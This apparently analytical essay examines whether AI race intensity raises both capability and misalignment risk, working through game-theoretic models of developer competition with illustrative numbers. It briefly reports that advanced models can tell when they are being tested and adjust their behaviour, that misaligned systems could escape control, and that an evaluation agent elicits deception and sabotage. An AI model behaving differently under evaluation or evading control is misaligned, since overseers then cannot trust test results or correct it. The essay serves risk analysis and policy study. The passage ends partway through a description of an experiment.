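# Competitive racing as a common cause of AI capability leads and weak alignment effort

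## What does it mean to call racing a common cause of capability and misalignment?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. People who worry about a catastrophe from misaligned AI usually have two conditions in mind: somebody builds a system able to do enormous damage, and that system has goals that lead it to do the damage. One natural way to estimate the risk is to put a probability on each condition and multiply. Call this the product model. Its capability factor is the probability that an AI system can cause a catastrophe if it tries. Its misalignment factor is the probability that the system pursues unintended goals in a way that would lead it to cause one. With a capability factor of 0.6 and a misalignment factor of 0.2, the product model gives 0.12, or 12 percent. (These figures are only for illustration, as are those in the other small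 worked cases below.)

The multiplication is right only if the two factors are independent, meaning that learning one doesn't change the odds of the other. A common cause breaks independence because it influences both factors and so makes them vary together, even though neither causes the other. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a paper on weighing evidence about whether AI systems are conscious, uses Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. Suppose one story in ten is wrong. Multiplying would give a one in a hundred chance of finding the error in both copies, but the chance is one in ten because the same newsroom wrote both.

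In this argument, competition between AI developers has the same role as the newsroom. Suppose an intense race and a calm one are equally likely. In the calm race the capability factor is 0.4 and the misalignment factor is 0.1; in the intense race they are 0.8 and 0.3. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.2, and their product is 0.12. But the chance that both conditions hold is the average of 0.04 and 0.24, which is 0.14, a sixth more than that product. (The extra 0.02 is the covariance of the two factors.) In this example the product model is correct within either race, and the error arises only when someone multiplies averages taken across both. A forecaster who already knows how intense the race is, and has set both factors accordingly, doesn't need to correct for this.

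Published estimates can avoid assuming that the probabilities they multiply are independent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied six probabilities, each after the first conditional on the premises before it, and got about 5 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2070. He raised that figure to more than 10 percent in 2022. He put 65 percent on it becoming possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of advanced system, and 40 percent on aligned versions being much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. But he warns that people may struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. The common-cause argument could therefore apply even to a careful estimate, because someone may label a probability as conditional on such systems existing but estimate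 it for a world with an average amount of competition.

### The premises

Two more terms are necessary. Race intensity is how much developers gain by arriving first and how close their rivals are. Alignment effort is the people, computing power and calendar time that developers spend on making a system pursue intended goals. The argument then runs:

1. Racing advances the capability of the leading system.
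2. Racing reduces alignment effort relative to what that system needs.
3. Less alignment effort, relative to need, makes misalignment more likely.

So the capability factor and the misalignment factor rise together, and the plain product understates the risk.

Premise 1 seems the least controversial. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most advanced AI, finds that first-mover advantages push research spending above what it would be without fierce competition. Developers act on what they believe about the prize for leading, so a mistaken belief that it is large would support premise 1 just as well as a correct one. An analysis in Lawfare gives reason to doubt that the prize is large, arguing that the contest between the United States and China has no finish line and offers only minimal rewards for a temporary lead.

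The argument depends mostly on premise 2. This has been a standard idea at least since *Racing to the precipice* (2013), a simple model in which teams skimp on precautions to finish first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a common view that safety and capability are substitutes, with safety work as an "alignment tax" that uses up computing power and time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and claims novelty only for breaking it down and measuring its size. But Carlsmith, who accepts the trade-off between alignment work and speed, points out that pharmaceutical companies also gain from being first and have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability have kept safety above a minimum level.

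### Which effort, and measured against what

Safety effort is a wider category than alignment effort. It also includes safeguards against misuse, security, testing and governance, and competition could plausibly raise the total while lowering the alignment part. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on a provider's AI model bear costs when the model is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally leads to more safety investment. This counts against a blanket claim that competition hurts safety, but in the paper's main model only the provider's customers compete, and the provider itself has no rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* fits premise 2 better. It predicts that fierce competition will bring considerable safety investment for many types of accident, while the leading companies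 neglect forward-looking research on unlikely but catastrophic ones.

A developer can also spend more on alignment every year and still fall further behind what its systems require. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that each choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). A firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses, while a safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once its capability exceeds the threshold, both firms face a shared risk of disaster, which never falls as the gap grows. If the threshold rises at a rate of 0.4, a firm already at or above it that races for one unit of time moves 0.6 further above it, although nobody has cut any alignment work. *How Could AI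 Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists capability and misalignment as separate risk variables without putting numbers on them, and includes a similar quantity, the capability of AI minus the capability to control it.

Measuring alignment effort against need makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. If need tracks capability, any speed-up counts as a fall in relative effort, and premise 2 adds little to premise 1. The more interesting version, which could turn out false, is that racing takes away people, computing power or time that developers would otherwise have spent on alignment before reaching the same level of capability.

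### The causal diagram

In a causal diagram, a positive arrow runs from race intensity to capability. A negative arrow runs from race intensity to alignment effort, and another negative arrow runs from alignment effort to misalignment. More intense racing therefore increases capability, and it also increases misalignment by reducing alignment effort.

Capability may also cause misalignment directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, assumes that a more capable system is more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. The two factors would then rise together even if there were only one developer and no race. This is another reason to distrust the plain product, but it also makes a correlation between capability and misalignment weak evidence about racing. Supporting the common-cause argument requires showing that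 race intensity changes alignment effort.

Some arrows work against the argument. One starts from the lead, which is how far the most capable developer is ahead of the next one, in capability or in months. A lead may pay for more alignment effort, because a developer with time in hand can stop and use it. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, when the risk of disaster is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the firm behind races while the firm ahead advances to a chosen distance above safety, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. (When the risk is low, racing wins out.)

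The other opposing arrows start from money and talent, which may raise both capability and alignment effort. Carlsmith mentions in passing that social responsibility correlates with access to resources and talent. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed when more firms are in the race, but extra resources may improve safety in a market with few firms. If money and talent do raise both, they are also a common cause, but with the opposite effect on the estimate. If we swap the misalignment factors in the earlier numbers, the world with a capability factor of 0.8 has a misalignment factor of 0.1, and the world with 0.4 has 0.3. The chance of both conditions falls to 0.10, so the plain product of 0.12 is now too high. The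 direction of the error depends on which arrows are stronger, which the diagram alone doesn't show.

### Two comparisons

"Harder races produce less careful AI" and "the developer in the lead is the least careful" are different claims that are easy to confuse. The first requires comparing a world or period of intense racing with a calmer one, while the second requires comparing leading developers with trailing ones within the same race.

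Racing can reduce alignment effort at every company even when the most capable company is also the most careful. Suppose that in a calm period the leader puts 30 percent of its resources into alignment and the follower 20 percent, and that in an intense race they put in 15 and 5. Racing has halved the leader's share and cut the follower's by three quarters, yet the leader is the more careful of the two in both periods. Someone who looked only at differences between companies would conclude that capability and care go together, and would miss that racing had reduced alignment effort at both. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this pattern. Unsafe choices in the experiment were more closely related to the state of the competition than to the level of risk or the players' attitudes to risk, and, as the title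 indicates, falling behind drove players to make them. An idealised game is very different from an AI company, but if developers behave like the players, the less careful ones will tend to be those that are behind.

Weak alignment effort can also cause a capability lead through a selection effect, in which less careful actors tend to win a race because carelessness is faster. Carlsmith describes how this might work. Actors who invest less in alignment scale up their systems faster, and if the others don't cut back in response, the least cautious actors could end up with the most powerful systems. Competitive pressure need not have made anyone less careful for this to happen.

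Which comparison matters depends on the estimate. A forecaster asking about the world over the next few decades doesn't know how intense the race will be, so the comparison between conditions is what counts. For an estimate about one company, or about whoever gets there first, differences between developers matter as well. The evidence that would bear on each is also different:

| Comparison | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
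|---|---|---|
| Between conditions | The same developers shorten testing or shrink alignment teams when rivals close in, and reverse this when the pressure eases | Alignment effort relative to need holds steady or rises as rivals close in |
| Between developers | At a given date, leading developers do less alignment work relative to need than trailing ones | Trailing developers do the least relative to need |

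A growing safety department settles neither question. The new staff may work on something other than alignment, and the systems may be outgrowing them.

### Who makes the argument and who denies it

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue for the premises in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which is about rivalry between the United States and China. They hold that building AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a race would probably shorten the time available for alignment and divert resources from safety research. They add that the actors most willing to abandon safety may build it first. This last claim is about the developers themselves rather than the conditions they work under, and it needs separate evidence.

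Milder versions of this claim are close to official opinion. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against those that put speed first. OpenAI, a leading developer, says in its Charter that it worries about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

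Opponents come in two kinds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, is of the first kind. He argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and would let it spend part of that lead on alignment. His argument is largely consistent with premise 2, since a wide lead is valuable partly because a close race is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the leader would want to spend its lead on alignment.

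Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, disputes premise 2. He argues that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts other models through realistic conversations and tries to elicit deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour, which a separate model then scores. Misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025 while capabilities rose, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This is evidence against the view that racing must make AI worse in absolute terms. It is weaker evidence against the claim that racing makes alignment worse than it would otherwise be, because we can't observe whether scores would have fallen faster with less competition. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested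 and sometimes adjust their behaviour, so falling scores may overstate the improvement. Rinehart acknowledges that the trend isn't guaranteed to hold as capabilities grow by another order of magnitude, and he makes an exception for Elon Musk's company xAI, which he calls "a different story altogether". Since xAI was in the same race in the same year, race intensity can't be the only factor in how well a developer does on alignment.

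## Why would a race speed up AI and cut safety work at the same time?

Premises 1 and 2 are both claims about incentives. A developer that cares about finishing first may go faster and take fewer precautions, even if it would prefer everybody to slow down. Game theory can show when this follows, and it can help show how much each premise has to assume. It can't show that real companies behave this way, because every result depends on what the modeller assumed about the developers' aims and the technology. The oldest of the models below supports only one of the two premises.

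### A race between teams of fixed ability

In *Racing to the precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

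A team gets a utility of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability counts relative to skipping precautions. When µ is large, teams tend to be far apart in capability, so the single point a team gains by dropping every precaution will rarely change who wins.

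Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same problem and choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.
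- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and it now wins with a less safe system. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium no team can do better by changing only its own choice, so the gain and the loss must be equal. Setting se/µ equal to 1/n gives s = µ/(en) when µ is below en. If µ is en or more, every team chooses complete safety. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 0.5. Five teams choose 0.2 and the risk is 0.8. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 0.6 with five.

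Extra teams increase the danger here because the expected harm to a team from cutting safety includes a factor of 1/n. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so its own carelessness probably won't cause the disaster. But a given cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the same ε/µ however many rivals it has.

This race is more dangerous when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. If every team knows every capability, the top team wins with a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, also capped at 1. The second team stops trying to overtake at that point. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to the top team's level s minus the lead, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the top team win is worth s(1 − e),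 and the two are equal when s is the lead divided by e. With two teams and µ = e = 1, the risk of disaster is two thirds under either kind of knowledge, compared with one half when no team knows any capability.

In both cases, teams in a stronger position are more careful. When teams know only their own capability, the most capable team always wins and is also the most careful, so there is no selection effect.

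The formula for public information also includes both parts of race intensity, since e is the gain from arriving first and the lead is the distance to the nearest rival. A higher e or a smaller lead reduces the winner's safety, as premise 2 requires. In 2013 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought the field was close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Developers can now compare their systems on public benchmarks, so the public-information case probably fits better today.

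The model doesn't include time. It sets capabilities at random before anyone makes a choice, so more intense racing doesn't make AI arrive sooner or make the winning system more powerful. It also assumes that the first AI is transformative. In the terms of the product model, the capability factor stays at 1 and only the misalignment factor changes. The race model therefore supports premise 2 but not premise 1, and it can't show both factors rising together.

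### Races in which developers choose power or speed

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player's decision about how loosely to restrain its technology affects both power and danger. For AI, this could mean deciding how much the system may do independently. A less restrained system is more powerful and so more likely to win, but if the least restrained system passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

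All players end up equally reckless, because a player with tighter restraints than a rival could loosen them to match the rival's without adding any risk. The player who values winning most sets that common level. If a small advantage in strength is likely enough to decide the contest, everyone drops all restraint, even if they value the prize very little compared with survival and would be more careful developing alone.

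In Polborn's model, competition makes the technology both more powerful and more dangerous, as the common-cause argument requires. But this result follows from the set-up, which uses a single variable for power and danger. Players can't do alignment work that makes a powerful system safer, so the model doesn't include alignment effort.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models speed and safety as separate uses of a firm's scarce resources. Firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A firm that puts more resources into speed is more likely to get there first. Safety work delays AGI but lowers the probability that it is catastrophic once it arrives ("conditional doom risk" in the paper).

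They then consider fragmentation, where more firms share the same total resources. Each firm shifts towards speed. Suppose, for illustration, an industry has 100 units of computing power. If two firms each put 40 percent of their share into speed, 60 units go to safety. If four firms share the same 100 units and each puts 60 percent into speed, only 40 units go to safety. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Here premise 1 and the stronger version of premise 2, in which racing takes resources away from safety, both follow from the same cause.

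The model also has a critical market size. If the number of firms exceeds it, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for them, but they race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe a rival caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, likewise concludes that a race to AGI stops only if developers bear enough of the losses from ruin, and derives the level of private liability that would make waiting worthwhile again.

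Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on safety changes direction at the same critical market size. In a market with fewer firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers have room to pursue safety alongside capability. Above the critical size, they make AGI more dangerous. The effect of the money arrows in the causal diagram therefore depends on market size. In a small market, differences in funding push the capability and misalignment factors in opposite directions, so the plain product is too high, whereas in a large market they push both factors up and the plain product is too low. A handful of leading developers could plausibly fall on either side of the cutoff.

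### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Like Fudenberg and Koh, the economist Li Gan treats speed as the labs' main decision. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the lab chooses how much goes to capability research.

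Gan interprets the hazard, the rate of catastrophe at each moment, as the danger from misalignment. The hazard rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

Two forces make racing labs go faster than they would under a common rule, which is a single research share that binds every lab and maximises their joint payoff. (That payoff leaves out customers and everyone else whom a catastrophe would harm.)

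One reason is that labs compete for a commercial prize only one of them can win, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds. With three labs, a lab's chance of winning rises from one third when all are level to 55 percent when it is a year ahead of the other two. That gain comes entirely from its rivals' odds, so if all three labs arrived a year earlier, no lab's odds would change.

The other is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three labs have at stake, but a lab deciding whether to speed up counts only the danger to its own stake.

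We can compare the two forces by how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, this hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, the cost of waiting for profits. For a racing lab, the hazard externality adds 0.5 percent and the contest adds 7.5 percent, raising the hurdle to about 8.3 percent. The racing lab's hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half) and κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds (0.075 per month).

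The results below come from removing one force at a time. The paper doesn't list the 37 months, but they can be calculated from its formula for arrival dates.

| What drives the labs | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
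| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule removes 69 percentage points of risk. The share that comes from ending the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts risk by 63 points, or 91 percent of the total reduction. If the externality is removed first, ending the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it adds needs only a third of the usual incentive to speed up, and better odds of winning the prize are one such incentive.

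I wouldn't put much weight on any of these numbers as forecasts.

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls his inputs illustrative. He also assumed that racing labs would choose to spend 50 percent on capability research, and used the model to work out how strong the contest would have to be for them to do so. The model is therefore not evidence that labs race this hard.

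Some of the conclusions depend more on the inputs than others. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, a common rule still cuts it to about 4 percent. But the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 percent, so the hazard externality becomes the larger part. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, 50 percent is not an equilibrium, however strong the contest is.

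In this model, a race does harm by leaving less time for safety research. Labs devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety in every row of the table, but safety knowledge accumulates month by month, and a race leaves 18 months for it instead of 69. By the end of the longer takeoff, the extra knowledge has reduced the danger of a system of a given capability to roughly an eightieth of its level at the end of the race. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems, and in the baseline neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down at all.

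The labs reach the same capability having done less safety research, so this is more than the trivial version of premise 2, in which any speed-up counts as a fall in relative effort. But the model can't show whether competition reduces the safety share itself. Real companies need revenue from customers, whereas serving customers adds nothing to a lab's payoff in the game, so a lab that was free to choose would move computing power from customers to safety.

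Forcing labs to do more safety work helps less than one might expect. When Gan raises the safety share to 25 percent at every lab, racing labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only from 75 to about 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk is 4.1 percent. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can lower the risk without slowing the race. Restraint by a single lab also does little. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is still 57 percent.

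One complication for premise 1 is that all four rows of the table end at the same level of capability, so racing changes when labs reach that level but not whether they do. Racing labs finish well within three years of the start of the takeoff, while labs under a common rule take between three and ten years. More intense racing therefore raises the capability factor in a forecast with a deadline, provided that the deadline falls between or close to the two arrival dates. It has much less effect on a forecast of whether such systems will ever exist.

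### More rivals don't always mean more risk

An extra competitor has different effects in different models, so the number of competitors is not a reliable measure of race intensity. This table gives the probability of catastrophe with two competitors and with five. The figures in the first three rows come from putting numbers into the models' formulas.

| Model and settings | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|
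| *Racing to the precipice*, nobody knows any capability, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| *Racing to the precipice*, each team knows its own capability, µ = 10, e = 1 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Polborn, prize worth a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, moderate advantage to the stronger player | 7% | under 5% |
| Gan, baseline | 53% | 81% |

In Polborn's model, two competitors are the worst case. The system with the loosest restraints determines the risk whoever wins, so a player who loosens its restraints beyond everyone else's faces the full danger of catastrophe however many rivals it has. But with more rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide the winner. The second row has a different explanation. When ability matters a lot, only low-capability teams take risks, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

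In Gan's baseline, adding labs makes things worse because each lab considers a smaller fraction of the industry's hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. The baseline assumes that, for any given research share, the industry's total hazard stays the same as labs join. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, each lab may slow down as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

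Knowledge about rivals can also make a race more dangerous or slow it down, depending on what the labs know. The race in *Racing to the precipice* is more dangerous when competitors know how close the others are than when they don't. But if every lab in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the common rule's pace. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals. The size of the prize and the closeness of the rivals are therefore better measures of race intensity for comparing conditions than the number of companies.

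### Does safety have to cost speed?

All of these models assume that precautions slow a developer down or weaken its product. This assumption is most plausible for computing power, since a chip running safety experiments can't also be training a more capable model. It is also plausible for testing, because a company that delays a release can lose market share, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

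Carelessness can also slow a developer down, if it leads to accidents. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race over many rounds in which unsafe players work s times as fast as safe ones and avoid the cost of precautions, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Players tend to copy whoever is doing better. In a short race for a large prize, the outcome depends on the probability of a setback:

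- If it is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe play spreads through the population.
- If it is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), everyone would be better off if all played safe, but unsafe play spreads.
- If it is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe play spreads and also leaves the players better off on average.

If everybody is unsafe, gains come s times as fast, but each player keeps them only with probability one minus the chance of a setback. At the lower threshold, these two effects cancel out. When unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. So safe players can win despite being slower, but only if unsafe work is very likely to backfire. Between the thresholds, what is good for each player conflicts with what is good for all of them, and Han and colleagues think that regulation of a short race is necessary only in this range.

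Safe strategies do better in a long race, where what players earn along the way counts for more than finishing first. This holds even when the setback probability is 0.6, at which unsafe play dominates a short race. A widespread belief that the finish is near could therefore make developers less careful, even if nothing else about the competition changed.

Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares how competing firms and firms that maximise their joint profits deploy AI that may be unsafe. A first-mover advantage can lead competing firms to deploy too early. But firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experience without taking the risk themselves, and then too few enter. Premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike. The leading AI developers seem to fit that description fairly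 well, since they train similar kinds of model in similar ways, so competition is probably more likely to hasten their deployments than to delay them. However, the paper's result concerns deployment, and a company can postpone a release while it continues to build more capable systems internally.

Finally, safety work may improve the product. If customers want models that follow instructions and don't deceive them, some alignment work will pay for itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that investment in safety is hard to separate from investment in quality, and that a race can produce too much or too little safety research, depending on how its returns compare with those of other research.

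These incentives do little to prevent failures that appear only after the race is over. A setback deters carelessness if it happens early enough for the careless developer to lose its lead, and customers can reward only behaviour they can observe. A system that behaves well until it is capable of causing a catastrophe would cause its developer no setbacks or loss of customers before then. The assumption that safety work slows developers down is therefore strongest for the alignment work that matters most to the misalignment factor, which is research on problems that today's products don't yet have.

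## Does the leader of a race cut more corners than its followers?

A comfortable lead may make a developer more careful, because it can stop to check its work and still finish first. But skipping checks is also a way to get ahead, so the race may put developers that skip them in the lead. Both effects could occur in the same race.

### How a lead can make a developer careful

In *Racing to the precipice*, a winner with a larger lead takes more precautions when capabilities are public. But each team in that model chooses only once, so it can't slow down partway through the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, so a leader can pause and resume later.

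Fudenberg and Koh call the cautious pattern "pacing". A leader that has just reached the safety threshold slows to speed g, so that its capability rises as fast as safety does. The follower races until it draws level, and then both firms advance at g. (A leader that is already above the threshold may stop, either immediately or after racing a little further.) The leader is more careful than the follower while it is ahead, but its caution lets the follower catch up.

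The follower's haste does no harm in this game, because the risk depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by contrast, a catastrophe can start at any lab, so a leader's restraint doesn't remove the danger from the labs behind it. The first assumption is probably better if the main danger is reaching capabilities that nobody has handled before, and the second if it is handling familiar ones badly.

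Whether a leader will pace depends on three rates. When a firm races, its own progress makes its profit grow at a rate α. When its rival races, the rival's progress makes that profit shrink at a smaller rate β. The third rate is the hazard, which is how quickly a disaster would be likely to end both firms' profits if they raced from the threshold. (The hazard can rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant rate.) There are three cases:

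- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. This is the extra growth each gets when both race instead of pacing, and the danger isn't large enough to outweigh it.
- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but perpetual racing isn't. A leader now gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will.

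The upper cutoff doesn't include β because a firm that slows down alone loses some of its own growth while its rival grows as fast as before.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. The leader is on the threshold and slightly ahead. If both firms race from the start, the leader's discounted future profits are worth 0.345 times its current annual profit, with time measured in years. If the leader slows down and the follower keeps racing after drawing level, they are worth 0.340. If the leader slows down and the follower paces after drawing level, the paper's formulas give 0.370. So a lead alone doesn't make the firm careful, because it must also expect its rival to stop racing after catching up.

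Pacing can also fail if safety is too far behind. The leader then races forever, because it would lose years of growth by pausing and its existing capabilities would stay dangerous throughout the pause. The leader therefore has the least reason to stop when its capabilities are furthest beyond what alignment research can handle. Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay of L, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone can respond. When the hazard is in the middle range and never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough.

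Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but neither firm can speed up that progress, since the threshold rises at the same rate whatever they do. A careful leader in this model gives alignment research more time, which is one part of alignment effort, but no more people or computing power.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can begin with a lead and use it to be more cautious, but in a companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a lead is a sign that a firm was less cautious. Two firms start level and advance at the same speed until each stops for good, so if they stop at different times, the one that stops later is ahead. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a definite point. When they find out only after a delay, each would like to stop second, and if the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in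 which neither stops and disaster is certain.

### How a race can pick a careless winner

The selection effect is easiest to see with the scoring rule from *Racing to the precipice*, where a team's score is its capability c minus its safety level s. Suppose two teams each draw a capability at random between 0 and 1. One always sets s at 0.8 and the other at 0.3, and neither chooses its level strategically.

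The careful team gives up 0.5 more of its score, so it wins only if its capability is more than 0.5 above the careless team's. All possible pairs of capabilities form a square with sides of length 1, and the pairs where the careful team wins form a triangle in one corner with two sides of 0.5. The triangle's area is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.125, so the careless team wins 87.5 percent of the time.

The winner's expected safety is 0.875 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 0.8, or about 0.36, while the average safety of the two teams is 0.55. The risk of disaster is one minus the winner's safety, so a forecaster who used the average would put the risk at 45 percent when it is about 64 percent. This gap exists even though neither team changed its behaviour because of the race.

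The effect weakens as capability varies more. If capability ranges from 0 to µ instead of from 0 to 1, and µ is at least 0.5, the careless team wins with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5/µ)²/2.

| Capability ranges from 0 to | Careless team wins | Winner's expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 87.5% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.53 |

The careless team's advantage is always 0.5, which decides the race when the teams are close in capability. But the average gap between their capabilities is a third of µ, or about 3.3 when µ is 10.

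A closer race can therefore raise the winning system's misalignment factor even if no developer reduces its alignment effort. This mechanism is separate from premise 2, and someone who looked only for safety cuts at individual companies would miss it. Having more entrants also strengthens the effect. With five careful and five careless teams and capabilities between 0 and 1, a careless team wins about 99 percent of the time.

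A careful team can still win, but it has to be very capable. In the two-team example, careful winners have an average capability of 0.83, compared with 0.55 for careless winners. If a leading AI developer turns out to be careful, this may be partly because only an unusually strong developer could be careful and still lead.

The example assumes that the teams differ in safety for reasons unrelated to their position, such as their values or their beliefs about the danger. It also assumes that the careful team doesn't respond to its rival. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. If the careful team cut its safety to 0.3 to keep up, the two teams would be equally careless and there would be no selection effect, but the winner's safety would fall from an expected 0.36 to 0.30. So even if leaders and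 followers are equally careful, racing may still have reduced safety.

Carelessness can also spread because developers copy successful rivals, as in the race that Han and colleagues modelled in *To regulate or not*. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates a version of that race in which each developer is always safe or always unsafe. Compared with a race in which everyone competed with everyone, unsafe play was significantly less common when a few developers had many competitors and most had few, but about as common when developers were on a grid and competed only with their neighbours. The AI industry is very unequal, so copying may spread carelessness less than it would among similar firms. However, the simulated developers can't change their behaviour when they get ahead or fall behind, so these results are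 only about how carelessness spreads through copying.

### What people did in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to act as companies in a technological race between two players. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more points than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did.

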